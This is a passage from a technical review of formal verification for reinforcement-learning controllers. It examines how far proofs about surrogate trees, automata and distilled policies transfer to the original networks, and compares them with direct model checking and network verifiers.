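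After a failed check, their method collects the critical pairs, which are combinations of an environment state and a memory state from which the controller is too unlikely to satisfy the property. For each pair, the controller gives a probability μ(a) to every action a. The method computes the entropy

H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a)

with the number of actions as the base of the logarithm. The entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. The method then averages the entropy over all critical pairs and compares the result with a threshold, such as 0.5.

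A high average means that the controller is close to guessing in states where its choice matters. The network has probably seen too few similar situations, so the method gives it more training. A low average means that the decisions are firm but wrong, and the method extracts a new controller with more memory. (An outline in the 2020 paper by Carr and colleagues states this rule the wrong way round, but the technical section uses it as described here.)

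The earlier five-state example shows the second case. The controller that always moves up fails the check. Its choices are deterministic, so the entropy is 0 and the method adds a memory state, which produces a controller that passes.

Experiments support the idea that adding memory does not make up for too little training. Controllers with more memory tended to make more random decisions when the network had few training runs, and less random ones when it had many. In most of the test problems, memory beyond six to eight states helped little. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also objects that the computation needed for such extraction grows exponentially with the size of the network's hidden state, which restricts it to small networks.

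For an ethical rule, the test has a more basic weakness, because a network can also break the rule when the entropy of its choice is low. Suppose the delivery robot's network takes a photo without consent with probability 0.02. The entropy of this choice is only 0.14, so the method would add memory. If the controller has copied the network correctly, more memory won't help, but the method turns to retraining only after it reaches its memory limit. Replaying the critical cases on the original network first would reveal the problem sooner.

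To retrain the network, the method starts new runs in the critical states. It takes the correct actions from a policy that a model checker computed for an easier version of the problem, in which the agent can see everything. The network learns to imitate these runs, and the method then extracts and checks a new controller. On a navigation problem, the number of critical states fell as the probability of success rose, with little improvement after eight rounds. Of the 312 seconds spent on this problem, training took 66% and verification took 0.7%.

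### Restarting training where the check failed

König and colleagues use counterexamples in a similar way in *VESPA*, but they retrain a decision tree instead of a network. If their verifier finds a violation, it returns the set of states in which the violation occurs. Those states are a poor place to start training, because a pole that has already tipped too far can't be brought back upright. The method therefore traces the violation back through the actions that led to it, by 10 steps for the cart-pole task and by all 200 for the mountain car. Half of the new training runs start in the earlier regions found this way, and the other half start in ordinary starting states so that the tree still handles those well. The method then verifies the new tree.

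On the mountain car task, the original trees provably reached the goal from only 55.7% of the starting regions on average. König and colleagues retrained them with counterexamples in 60 runs of up to five rounds each, and 53 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every permitted starting position. When they ran the same loop with only ordinary starting states, 46 of 60 runs succeeded, so much of the improvement came from additional training and a smaller part came from the counterexamples. The size of that smaller part is uncertain because the 60 runs started from just six different trees.

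On the cart-pole task, the full retraining raised the average number of steps verified as safe to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 without counterexamples, but no run ended with a proof that all 200 steps were safe. The trees' average score fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest it fell because the new training runs ended at step 200, while the score counts up to 500 steps.

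This kind of retraining can teach a rule only if the reward reflects it. On the cart-pole task, König and colleagues subtracted 100 points as soon as the system became unsafe. For the delivery robot, somebody would have to add a penalty for entering occupied crossings. Carr and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their training examples from a policy computed to satisfy the formula.

### Repairing the tree or the network

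Repairing the tree is enough if the tree will control the robot, but if the network stays in control, the repair can hide the fault that the check found.

Suppose the network ignores pedestrians with umbrellas, as in the earlier example, but this time the extracted tree has the same fault. The check fails, and replay confirms that the network has the fault. Someone then adds a node at the top of the tree that outputs "wait" at every crossing where the sensor reports a person. The tree now passes, but the network still breaks the rule as often as before. This resembles fairwashing, even if nobody meant to deceive. Overall fidelity falls by only about 0.1 percentage points, because umbrellas affect just one decision in 1,000.

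A surrogate should change only to match the network more closely. If the network itself violates the rule, the network has to change, for example through retraining with a penalty for the violation. Retraining can alter its behaviour elsewhere, so the old surrogate and any properties proved for it are not evidence about the retrained network. One has to extract a new surrogate, measure its fidelity and check every rule again, including those that passed before.

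It is also worth keeping all confirmed counterexamples and replaying them on each new version of the network, which takes little effort and immediately shows whether an old fault has returned. The replays should include variations, such as different crossings, walking speeds and umbrella colours, in case the network has merely memorised the original cases.

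## What a verified surrogate shows about the original network

When a surrogate passes its check, the proof covers only the surrogate, and there is no counterexample to replay on the network. For example, a tree whose only action is "wait" never enters an occupied crossing, so it satisfies the crossing rule, and it could be presented as the surrogate of any network. A conclusion about the network therefore also requires a limit on how often the network and the surrogate choose different actions.

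### Complete and nearly complete agreement

In the simplest case, the surrogate has been compared with the original on every input in a finite set. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes this case for circuits, which are parts of a language model that can still do a task when the rest is switched off. A small surrogate network imitates the circuit, and a solver compares a short symbolic program with the surrogate. If the surrogate matches the circuit and the program matches the surrogate on every input in the set, then the program also matches the circuit on those inputs. It may still be wrong about any input outside the set.

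Perfect agreement on a sample is much weaker evidence. Somani searched a model the size of GPT-2 for small circuits that choose the right closing bracket. One circuit made no mistakes on the 256 prompts used to select it, but made nine on 256 new prompts. Another, selected on 512 prompts, made one mistake on 256 new ones. A surrogate for the delivery robot could likewise match every recorded decision and still differ from the network at the next crossing.

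### From disagreements to violations

When the surrogate doesn't always agree with the network, the rate of disagreement still limits how much their violation rates can differ. Suppose both are deterministic and make the same trip, with the same starting state and the same chance events, so that the same pedestrians appear and the sensor misses the same people.

1. As long as both choose the same actions, they pass through the same states, and either both break the rule or neither does.

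2. If only one of them breaks the rule, they must have disagreed at some earlier step, in a state that both had reached.

3. The probability of at least one disagreement during a trip is at most the sum of the probabilities of a disagreement at each step.

4. With H steps and an average disagreement rate of ε per step, this sum is H × ε.

If p(network) and p(surrogate) are the probabilities of a violation within the horizon, it follows that

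|p(network) − p(surrogate)| ≤ H × ε

One can measure ε on the runs of either policy, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. The runs must have the same starting states as the check, and every step must count equally. A test set with extra occupied crossings, or an evenly spaced grid of states, gives a different number that can't be used in this formula. For policies that choose at random, the disagreement in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the network goes with probability 2% and the surrogate never does, the disagreement is 0.02. If the network has memory, the surrogate must receive the same full sequence of observations.

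The bound has one factor of H, whereas the imitation bound of Ross and colleagues has two, because their penalty can recur at every later step, while a trip with any violations is counted only once. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) instead bounds the gap in reward by how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. This bound can be tighter, but estimating it requires comparing runs of both policies.

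No better bound follows from H and ε alone. Suppose that on one trip in ten, the network differs from the surrogate at a single step, where it enters an occupied crossing. Then ε is 0.1/200, or 0.0005, and H × ε is 0.1, which equals the difference between their violation rates.

### The bound applied to the drones

In the drone study by Farooq and Iqbal, the trees disagreed with the networks on 2.1% of held-out states, and episodes lasted up to 200 steps, so H × ε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. The model checker computed a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, which makes the upper bound for the networks 0.003 + 4.2 = 4.203. This bound rules out nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal state the same bound and call it vacuous.

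The situation is slightly worse than that, because the 2.1% is a rate per drone. A disagreement by any of the five can cause a collision, so the bound for the whole team can be as high as 21. The bound also covers only the difference between trees and networks. It doesn't account for the random actions added at the leaves or the estimates of how the other drones behave, both of which are part of the PRISM model that produced the 0.3%.

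Growing larger trees would not have helped much. Increasing the maximum depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of nodes, to about 4,200, but raised fidelity only from 97.9% to 98.3%. The bound for one drone would still be 3.4.

To show that the collision probability stays below 1%, the bound can add at most 0.7 percentage points to the 0.3%. ε could then be at most 0.007/200, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions. If a test on n independent states finds no disagreement, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the test would need about 86,000 independent states with no disagreement. Farooq and Iqbal tested 20,000 states and found 420 disagreements (2.1%).

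Test decisions may be less independent than they seem. Somani's first set of 128 test prompts turned out to contain 16 prompts, each repeated eight times, and consecutive decisions in one episode can be almost as repetitive. Comparing whole episodes avoids this problem, because only the episodes have to be independent of each other. The share of episodes with at least one disagreement also limits the gap between the violation rates. About 430 independent episodes without any disagreement would be enough to put an upper bound of 0.7% on that share. These episodes contain up to 86,000 decisions, so the amount of work is similar.

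### The crossing robot

The tree that waits for every pedestrian passes the check, breaking the rule on only 0.2% of trips. It agrees with the network 99.5% of the time, more than any of the drones' trees do. But the network drives on when a pedestrian comes from the left. This happens with probability 0.05 at each of the 20 crossings, so the network breaks the rule on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of trips.

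This is consistent with the bound, since H × ε is 200 × 0.005 = 1, which allows any violation rate for the network. Trips average one disagreement each, but some contain two or more and others none, so the rate is 64% rather than 100%.

Counting only the disagreements that can affect the rule gives a tighter bound for this robot. If a disagreement between crossings can only delay the robot, then only disagreements at occupied crossings affect the rule. An average trip has two occupied crossings, so the bound becomes twice the disagreement rate there. Since 0.2% of the 1% limit is already taken up, that rate must be at most 0.4%. A test would need 750 independent occupied crossings without a disagreement, compared with 75,000 ordinary decisions for the general bound. One could also ignore disagreements in which the network waits and the tree goes, since they can't add violations by the network.

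This shortcut depends on the premise about delays, because a disagreement ten metres earlier also matters if it can bring the robot to the crossing too fast to stop. Farooq and Iqbal suggest deriving tighter bounds for rules that only some disagreements can affect, but leave this to future work.

### Comparing the drones' trees and networks in simulation

Since their bound was useless, Farooq and Iqbal tested by experiment whether the findings about the trees held for the original networks. They ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with the probabilities that PRISM had computed from the trees.

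| Property | Required | Computed from trees | Networks in simulation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| Drones capture at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Drones capture all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
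| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The difference is at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety properties, which come first in the table, and up to 4.4 on the others. The verdict is the same for trees and networks in all six rows, although a 45% requirement would have produced different verdicts in the fifth.

The networks did slightly better on every property than the figures computed for the trees, and each difference is larger than its margin of error. The differences come partly from the random actions in the PRISM model. Without those actions, the computed figure for boundary violations falls to 1.9% and the one for minimum distance rises to 97.6%, both closer to the networks' results.

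Farooq and Iqbal explain the pattern by where the trees and networks disagreed. Of all disagreements, 68% were in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within communication range. Only 7% were within two squares of another drone, where a wrong move can cause a collision. This would explain why the collision figures match so well while the teamwork figures differ more.

The explanation is plausible, but the 7% doesn't show how well the trees copy the networks near a collision. Disagreements there make up about 0.15% of all decisions. If drones make 10% of their decisions that close to each other, the trees disagree with the networks on 1.5% of those decisions, but the rate rises to 15% if they make only 1% there. Farooq and Iqbal do not report the actual share.

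They also simulated only six of the 18 properties. The six leave out two of the five safety properties, those on deadlock and on staying connected. The result is good evidence for the properties they tested, with these networks and with drones starting at random positions. It doesn't support a general rule that a fidelity of 98% keeps the difference below one point, because the crossing robot has a fidelity of 99.5% and a difference of 64 points.

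### Why not just simulate the network?

One objection to the whole procedure is that the drone experiment didn't need the trees to show that the networks satisfy the 1% limit. Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks to find out whether the trees' collision figure applies to them. Those simulations alone show that the networks collide in about 0.2% of episodes, with a margin of 0.09 points, which is within the limit.

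For the delivery robot, 300 simulated trips without a violation would give 95% confidence that the network breaks the rule on fewer than 1% of trips. If it broke the rule on 1% of trips, the chance of seeing 300 in a row without a violation would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The network that ignores pedestrians from the left would have a 95% chance of a violation within the first three trips.

Checking the network through the tree takes more trips than simulating the network directly. The tree breaks the rule on 0.2% of trips, which leaves 0.8 percentage points of the limit for differences between the tree and the network. Comparing the two on whole trips would therefore require about 375 trips without a disagreement. Each of those trips involves running the network, so one could count its violations instead. The same is true for stricter limits. If the limit is L and the surrogate's violation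 rate is q, simulation needs about 3/L trips without a violation, while the surrogate route needs about 3/(L − q) trips without a disagreement, which is never fewer.

A good network can fail the simulation test. A network that always obeys the robot's sensor still breaks the rule on 0.2% of trips, so it has a 45% chance of at least one violation in 300 trips. A longer test of 473 trips allows one violation and supports the same conclusion.

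On the narrow question of whether the network follows the rule on ordinary trips, I don't see how the surrogate could be the better option in this comparison.

 Its advantages lie elsewhere, in the cases that ordinary trips rarely include and in the help it gives with finding and explaining faults.

### What the surrogate adds

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover the system's operating conditions. Suppose one trip in 1,000 starts from a side gate that opens onto a school path, and the network always drives straight across it. A sample of 300 trips has a 74% chance of including none from this gate. As with the foggy trips described earlier, the danger would be hard to see in the overall rate, because trips from the gate add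 at most 0.1 percentage points to it.

A model checker can compute the probability of a violation for each starting state in the model, including rare ones. For trees with continuous states, König and colleagues' verifier reports which regions of starting states are safe. Simulating 300 runs would almost never reveal a failure as rare as the one in their cart-pole tree.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how a search can cover rare cases systematically. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original design used a large table of rules, which engineers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Bak and Tran analysed an approximation of this system in which a program rounds the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They began with every possible near-collision,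 in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time. If this search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system can steer the aircraft from a normal start into a near-collision.

When the search found such a path, they made the rounding finer and repeated the search until they had cases where the original networks, without rounding, also failed. They found these failures even though they assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's speed, they proved the rounded system safe, but that proof doesn't cover the original networks. The failures are not evidence against the original table, because the networks are an imperfect copy of it.

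A surrogate's fidelity is also less certain for rare starts. Farooq and Iqbal's program can repeat the check for other starting positions, such as drones that start in a cluster, without extracting new trees. But they measured fidelity for random starts, and most disagreements occurred in crowded areas, so the trees may be least accurate for clustered starts. A pass from a rare start is best treated as untested until somebody has run the network from the same start. A failure gives the tester a specific start to try on the network.

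The short counterexamples described in the previous section are useful for the same reason.

Unlike a violation rate, a tree can also suggest why something happens. Farooq and Iqbal's trees are too large to read as a whole, but the researchers report that tracing the paths to the leaves where collisions are likely gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. They also used the trees to explain a failed property, which required the drones to take on different roles more often than they did. In the parts of the trees that matter for roles, the most common tests concerned the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. The researchers conclude that the drones specialise when an opportunity arises and don't plan their roles.

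This is a reasonable hypothesis about the networks, but so far it explains only the trees. The role property is not among the six properties simulated with the networks, and a tree can test only the features its designers supplied. One could test the hypothesis by moving a target closer to one drone, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the network changes that drone's role.

### Statistical guarantees for automata

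For automata, Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove the same guarantee for random testing alone and for their property-directed loop, which checks a surrogate. They call a network ε-approximately correct if a randomly drawn word has a probability below ε of being both accepted by the network and forbidden by the rule. If a network passes either check, it is ε-approximately correct with probability at least 1 − γ. The automaton makes short counterexamples easier to find but doesn't strengthen this guarantee.

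The number of random words required is

n = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an observed share differs from the true one by more than ε. With n words, that probability is at most 2e^(−2nε²), and setting this bound equal to γ gives the formula. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives about 18,400 words.

The 2020 paper by Khmelnitsky and colleagues gives a formula for the number of words to test, but it prints ε and γ the wrong way round, so the formula does not match the guarantee they prove. This made no difference in their experiments, where both were 0.0005, but it can be serious with other values. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the correct formula gives about 1.8 million words and the printed one about 1,500. That is too few, because the guarantee requires about 3,000 words even if none of them reveals a mistake.

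Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when a test finds no mistakes. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore compared the automaton with the network using the same smaller sample size as Mayr and colleagues. With ε and γ at 0.0005, the first comparison needs about 16,600 words, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require 16.6 million. The sample grows with each further comparison, because each one is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. The larger samples halve the permitted risk each time, which keeps the total risk below γ.

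All these guarantees depend on how the program draws the words. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues make every symbol equally likely and end the word with a fixed probability at each step. Suppose the delivery robot has three events, a word ends with probability 0.1 at each step, and nearly every real delivery follows the same routine of ten events. The chance of drawing this routine is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ / 3¹⁰, or about one in 1.7 million. A network that breaks the photo rule on this routine, and therefore on nearly every delivery, could easily pass with ε = 0.0005.

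Drawing the words from recorded deliveries would solve this problem, but the test would then include few withdrawals of consent. It is better to run two tests and report them separately. The first uses realistic sequences to estimate how often the network breaks the rule in practice, and the second uses sequences with many unusual events to look for faults.

### Bisimulation bounds

The methods described so far assume that a model of the environment is available. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method that learns the model from recorded runs of the network and bounds how much it differs from the real environment. An encoder turns each state into a short string of bits, some of which record which of the rule's predicates are true. A second component learns the probabilities of moving from one string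 to another. The method also trains a distilled policy, which chooses actions based on the string and serves as the surrogate. A model checker can then examine the distilled policy in the learned model.

Delgrange and colleagues use bisimulation to compare the model with reality. Two states are bisimilar if the same predicates are true in both and, for every action, both have the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. An agent that takes the same actions from either state then has the same probability of breaking a rule. Learned models are never that exact, so the method measures a distance between states. This distance is 0 for bisimilar states and grows with the largest difference in any property the logic can express. These properties are discounted, so an event counts for less the later it happens.

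The distance is hard to compute, but there is a bound that one can estimate from runs. Let L be the transition loss, the average difference between the next state that actually occurs and the model's prediction. The average distance between a real state and its copy in the model is then at most

γL / (1 − γ)

where γ is now the discount factor. The formula resembles H × ε, with an error per step multiplied by an effective number of steps. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99.

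By the sample size that Delgrange and colleagues derive, only about 33,400 steps are needed to estimate their upper limit on L to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. But the multiplier also applies to the error in this estimate, so estimating the final bound to within 0.01 would take more than 300 million steps.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) presents a version that distils policies up to ten times faster and builds the losses directly into training, and tests it on five control tasks with γ = 0.99. The estimated transition losses ranged from 0.13 for the lunar lander to 0.65 for the acrobot, a jointed arm that has to swing itself upwards. These losses give error bounds of about 13 and 64, which are too large to be informative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For the cart-pole task, the model checker computed a discounted failure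 probability of 0.032, with an error bound of about 40. Reducing that bound to 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001 instead of 0.40. The true losses may be smaller than these estimates, which also count some of the model's own randomness as error, but the experiments give no reason to think they are thousands of times smaller.

Even a tight bound would not apply to the original network. It compares the distilled policy in the learned model with the same distilled policy in the real environment, and both papers state that the guarantees are "only valid for" this policy. They don't extend to the network because it needs the full state to choose an action, and the encoder has discarded part of that state. Running the network inside the learned model would require a parallel run in the real environment to supply the discarded information, which rules out ordinary model checking.

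Delgrange and colleagues compare the distilled policy with the network by average reward over 30 episodes. Their 2023 method also trains the distilled policy to visit states similar to those the network visits. Neither the comparison nor the training limits how often the two disagree in rule-relevant states. They list one difference between the two as a benefit. The distilled policy chooses in the same way in all states with the same string, so distillation can remove erratic behaviour that the network has in similar situations.

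Distillation could remove the fault that an ethical check is meant to find. Suppose the encoder gives the same string to a pedestrian from the left and one from the right, and the distilled policy waits for both. A tight bisimulation bound could then show that the distilled policy keeps the crossing rule on real streets, even though the original network breaks it on 64% of trips.

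## Checking the network directly or deploying the surrogate

A proof about a surrogate applies to the original network only as far as the two agree, and the bounds on their disagreement are usually too loose to be useful. There are four ways to avoid relying on an imperfect copy: computing the network's action in every state, converting the network into a tree that always agrees with it, deploying the surrogate tree in place of the network, or using a verifier built for neural networks.

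### Asking the network in every state

COOL-MC, the tool behind Gross's bridge-maintenance study, connects a trained network to the model checker Storm. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), the program starts in the initial state of the environment model and runs the network to get an action. It adds every state that this action can lead to, runs the network again in each of them, and continues until no new states appear. This produces the Markov chain induced by the network, which Storm then checks. There is no surrogate, so there is no fidelity to measure. The number of neurons matters little, because the program runs the network without analysing its weights.

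The first version handled a network that chooses at random by following only its most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead follows every action with a probability above zero and weights the transitions by those probabilities. In a climbing game with falling objects, following only the most likely actions gave a probability of 0 for an eventual collision, while checking the full policy gave a probability of 1. The more accurate check increased the chain from 8,192 states to 40,960 and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

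Almost all of that time went into building the chain, at about 31 states per second. At this speed, a model with a billion states would take a year. The method also needs a discrete environment model and a network without memory.

The delivery robot's model could be small enough to check the network directly in every state. With 200 positions and four yes-or-no facts (whether a pedestrian is present, comes from the left, carries an umbrella and shows up on the sensor), it has at most 3,200 states, and checking them all would take under two minutes. The check would show that the network ignores pedestrians from the left. But if the network reads camera images, somebody has to supply an image for each state, and the network might act differently on another image of the same scene.

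### A network that treats sepsis

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied COOL-MC to a neural network that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study used an existing environment model based on about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The model groups patients' conditions into 716 clusters, each described by 47 features such as age, blood pressure and recent doses. At each step, the network chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

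Storm computed probabilities for the trained network and also the best and worst values that any policy could achieve:

| Outcome in the model | Probability | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient survives | 87.5% | the network, which equals the best possible policy |
| Patient survives | 63.3% | the worst possible policy |
| Patient survives without ever receiving either treatment | 21.6% | the network |
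| Patient receives the maximum dose of both at some point | 10.3% | the network |
| Patient develops severe organ dysfunction | at least 44.3% | every policy |

Knowing the limits on what any policy can achieve helps with writing a rule. No policy could satisfy a rule that at most 40% of patients may develop severe organ dysfunction, so failing that check would not show a fault in this network. In the bridge study, the network violated safety with probability 3.5% although another policy could have reached 0%, so the violation was due to the network.

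A perfect survival score can also hide a weakness. To find out what the network relied on, Gross shuffled the values of one feature at a time and recorded whether the chosen action changed. In 93.4% of states, the most important feature was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Removing this feature also lowered survival the most. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust earlier dosing without paying much attention to the patient's condition, and that it could fail when the earlier dosing doesn't match that condition. Alternatively, the network may use the previous dose mainly to tell the clusters apart, since it only ever receives 716 different inputs.

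The study shows that a model checker can precisely analyze a trained network's life-and-death decisions. It doesn't show that these decisions are ethical, because none of the reported properties is an ethical rule. Gross suggests checking how often the network withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, and whether some groups of patients survive less often, but reports neither result. The network's optimal score is less surprising given how it was trained. Gross first trained it to copy the best policy that Storm had found. During further training, a shield (a program that overrides unwanted actions) replaced every suboptimal choice.

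Gross gives two reasons to use a network even if Storm can compute the best policy. The network can respond to patients outside the model, and the chain of a single policy can be much smaller than the full model. In this study, however, the chain kept all 717 states (the clusters and a starting state), and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045. The proof also doesn't cover patients outside the model, because the program ran the network only on the average patient in each cluster. Gross warns that the records date from 2001 to 2012 and that the results should not guide medical practice.

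Direct checking is convenient when a network changes often, since nobody has to extract a new surrogate each time. In the weight-space study, language models wrote the weights of small policy networks, and Storm checked the networks. In one run, a language model edited a network to match a set of optimal actions more closely. The network's accuracy rose to 98.4%, but it broke a rule about keeping a reserve of fuel. Gross passed the check's result back to the language model, which repaired the network in one round.

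### Converting the network exactly

We can also turn a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs) into a tree that chooses the same action as the network for every input. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which ReLUs output 0, the network reduces to a linear function.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a network whose one hidden neuron outputs x if x is positive. The three actions receive the scores 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output, so the network chooses the third action if x is above 0.001 and the first otherwise. The equivalent tree first tests whether x is above 0, which determines whether the neuron is on, and then whether x is above 0.001.

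For larger networks, their algorithm applies three rules at each node:

1. If some neuron can be either on or off for the inputs that reach this node, split the inputs into these two cases.

2. If every neuron's status is settled but more than one action can still have the highest score, split where the scores of two of them are equal.

3. If a single action always has the highest score, make the node a leaf with that action.

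The tree and the network never disagree, so the disagreement rate in the transfer bound is zero, apart from possible rounding errors when a computer runs them.

The drawback is that the tree can be very large. If every neuron doubled the number of branches, a network with one hidden layer of d neurons would need 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, according to *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024). For 64 neurons, that is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹. Chang and colleagues avoid most of these nodes by leaving out combinations of branches that no input can produce. They prove that the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent depends on the number of inputs. For the cart-pole task, which has four inputs, doubling the width of one hidden layer can make the tree about 16 times as large. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, the bound is too large to be useful.

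Converting each test network to a tree took less than a minute. When each run was verified a few steps at a time, verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks on the mountain car task over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on the cart-pole task over 25 steps. The trees helped less when a solver had to check the whole run at once. For a mountain-car network with a single hidden neuron, the check took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps, and for its three-leaf tree beyond 64 steps. On the cart-pole task, no check of a network or a tree got past 10 steps in that time.

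Chang and colleagues used their own solver for both and left a comparison with leading network verifiers to future work, so the advantage over the best available tools may be smaller. Exact conversion also does not solve the problem of short horizons, because 25 steps of the cart-pole task last only half a second.

### Replacing the network with the tree

If the tree replaces the network as the controller, as Bastani and colleagues intended for VIPER, the proof applies to the system in use, and the tree's fidelity to the network no longer matters.

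However, the tree may perform worse than the network. On the half-cheetah task, in which a simulated robot learns to run, a VIPER tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 points, about 4% below the network's 4,189. A similar loss might only slow a delivery robot's trips, but in a hospital, a fall in survival of four percentage points would mean 40 more deaths per 1,000 patients. A proof that the tree obeys some other rule could hardly justify those deaths.

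Trees small enough to read can lose more. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared trees with at most 16 leaves against networks on 17 tasks. They obtained some trees with VIPER and trained others directly with their own method, DTPO. Some of the average scores were:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Better of two networks |
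|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, with the pole hanging down at first | 444 | 414 | 599 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Slippery 12-by-12 maze | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

A tree trained to copy a network can inherit its failures. On the navigation task, VIPER's teacher network scored 0, so the tree did too. DTPO trains a tree without a teacher. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, runs this policy for 10,000 steps, and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then fits a new tree that makes those actions more likely, and keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective. After up to 1,500 rounds, it fixes each leaf to its most likely action. A network helps estimate the value of states during training, but the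 finished policy doesn't use it.

A program can also search for a tree without training. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) describes a program that goes through all trees up to a given size, with cut-offs from a fixed list, and tests them in a simulator. The program skips many trees because they would produce the same run as one already tested. For example, if a tree tests whether a speed is at least 1, and the lowest speed that passed this test during the run was 2.3, then a cut-off of 2 would produce the same run. For trees of depth two on the cart-pole task, skipping reduced the number of trees tested from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2.

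The method finds the best tree of a given size for the chosen cut-offs and starting states, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree. It also requires a simulator without randomness, so it can't be used where pedestrians appear at random.

In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) search for small trees for environments with random outcomes, using a complete model of the environment. Their method can also shrink an existing tree. In a model with 1.5 million states, it made one tree 90% smaller while losing 1% of the optimal performance. As with pruning, the smaller tree should be checked against the ethical rule again.

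All these trees need inputs that are meaningful on their own, which is why Vos and Verwer left out image-based tasks. Language is at least as difficult. A recipient who writes "yes, but not my face" has not consented to every photo, and a tree that tests for the word "yes" would miss this. A network can translate images or text into features for the tree, but then the proof covers only what the tree does with those features.

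### Verifiers built for networks

Bastani and colleagues chose trees partly because networks were slow to verify. They tested how far a Pong input can change before the policy's action changes, which took under 3 seconds per state on the tree. On a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

That comparison dates from 2018. Leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes. The verifier starts with a rough approximation of the neurons. If this produces a spurious counterexample, the verifier makes the approximation more precise by picking one neuron and treating its "on" and "off" cases separately. The method resembles exact conversion but splits only the neurons that matter for the property.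 It can still be slow, and Kohler and colleagues cite a result that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Such tools are well suited to rules about single decisions, but checking a limit on the share of trips with a violation also requires a model of the environment.

Recurrent networks are harder to check because their decisions depend on a hidden state. A verifier that allows every combination of hidden-state values will report violations that no real history could cause. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Marzari and Marchesini, presents RNN-ProVe, which tries to exclude the impossible combinations. It records hidden states during training and uses them to train a classifier that predicts which hidden states can occur in a given situation. It then draws random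 hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts, and measures how often the network chooses a forbidden action.

They tested the method on robots that had to avoid obstacles on a grid. The table gives the share of hidden states that led to a forbidden action:

| Grid | Slower exact calculation | RNN-ProVe, with its error margin | Random hidden states without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 1.43% | 1.42% ± 1.0 points | 23.87% |
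| 8 by 8 | 13.01% | 13.37% ± 1.05 points | 21.24% |
| 16 by 16 | unfinished after 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 points | 4.94% |

On the 8-by-8 grid, the exact calculation took more than 17 minutes, while RNN-ProVe's sampling took 0.02 seconds.

Marzari and Marchesini object to extracting automata because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. This objection is strong against methods that use a fixed grid, such as Omlin and Giles's, but weaker against L\* and the quantized bottleneck, which don't have to list every region of the hidden state.

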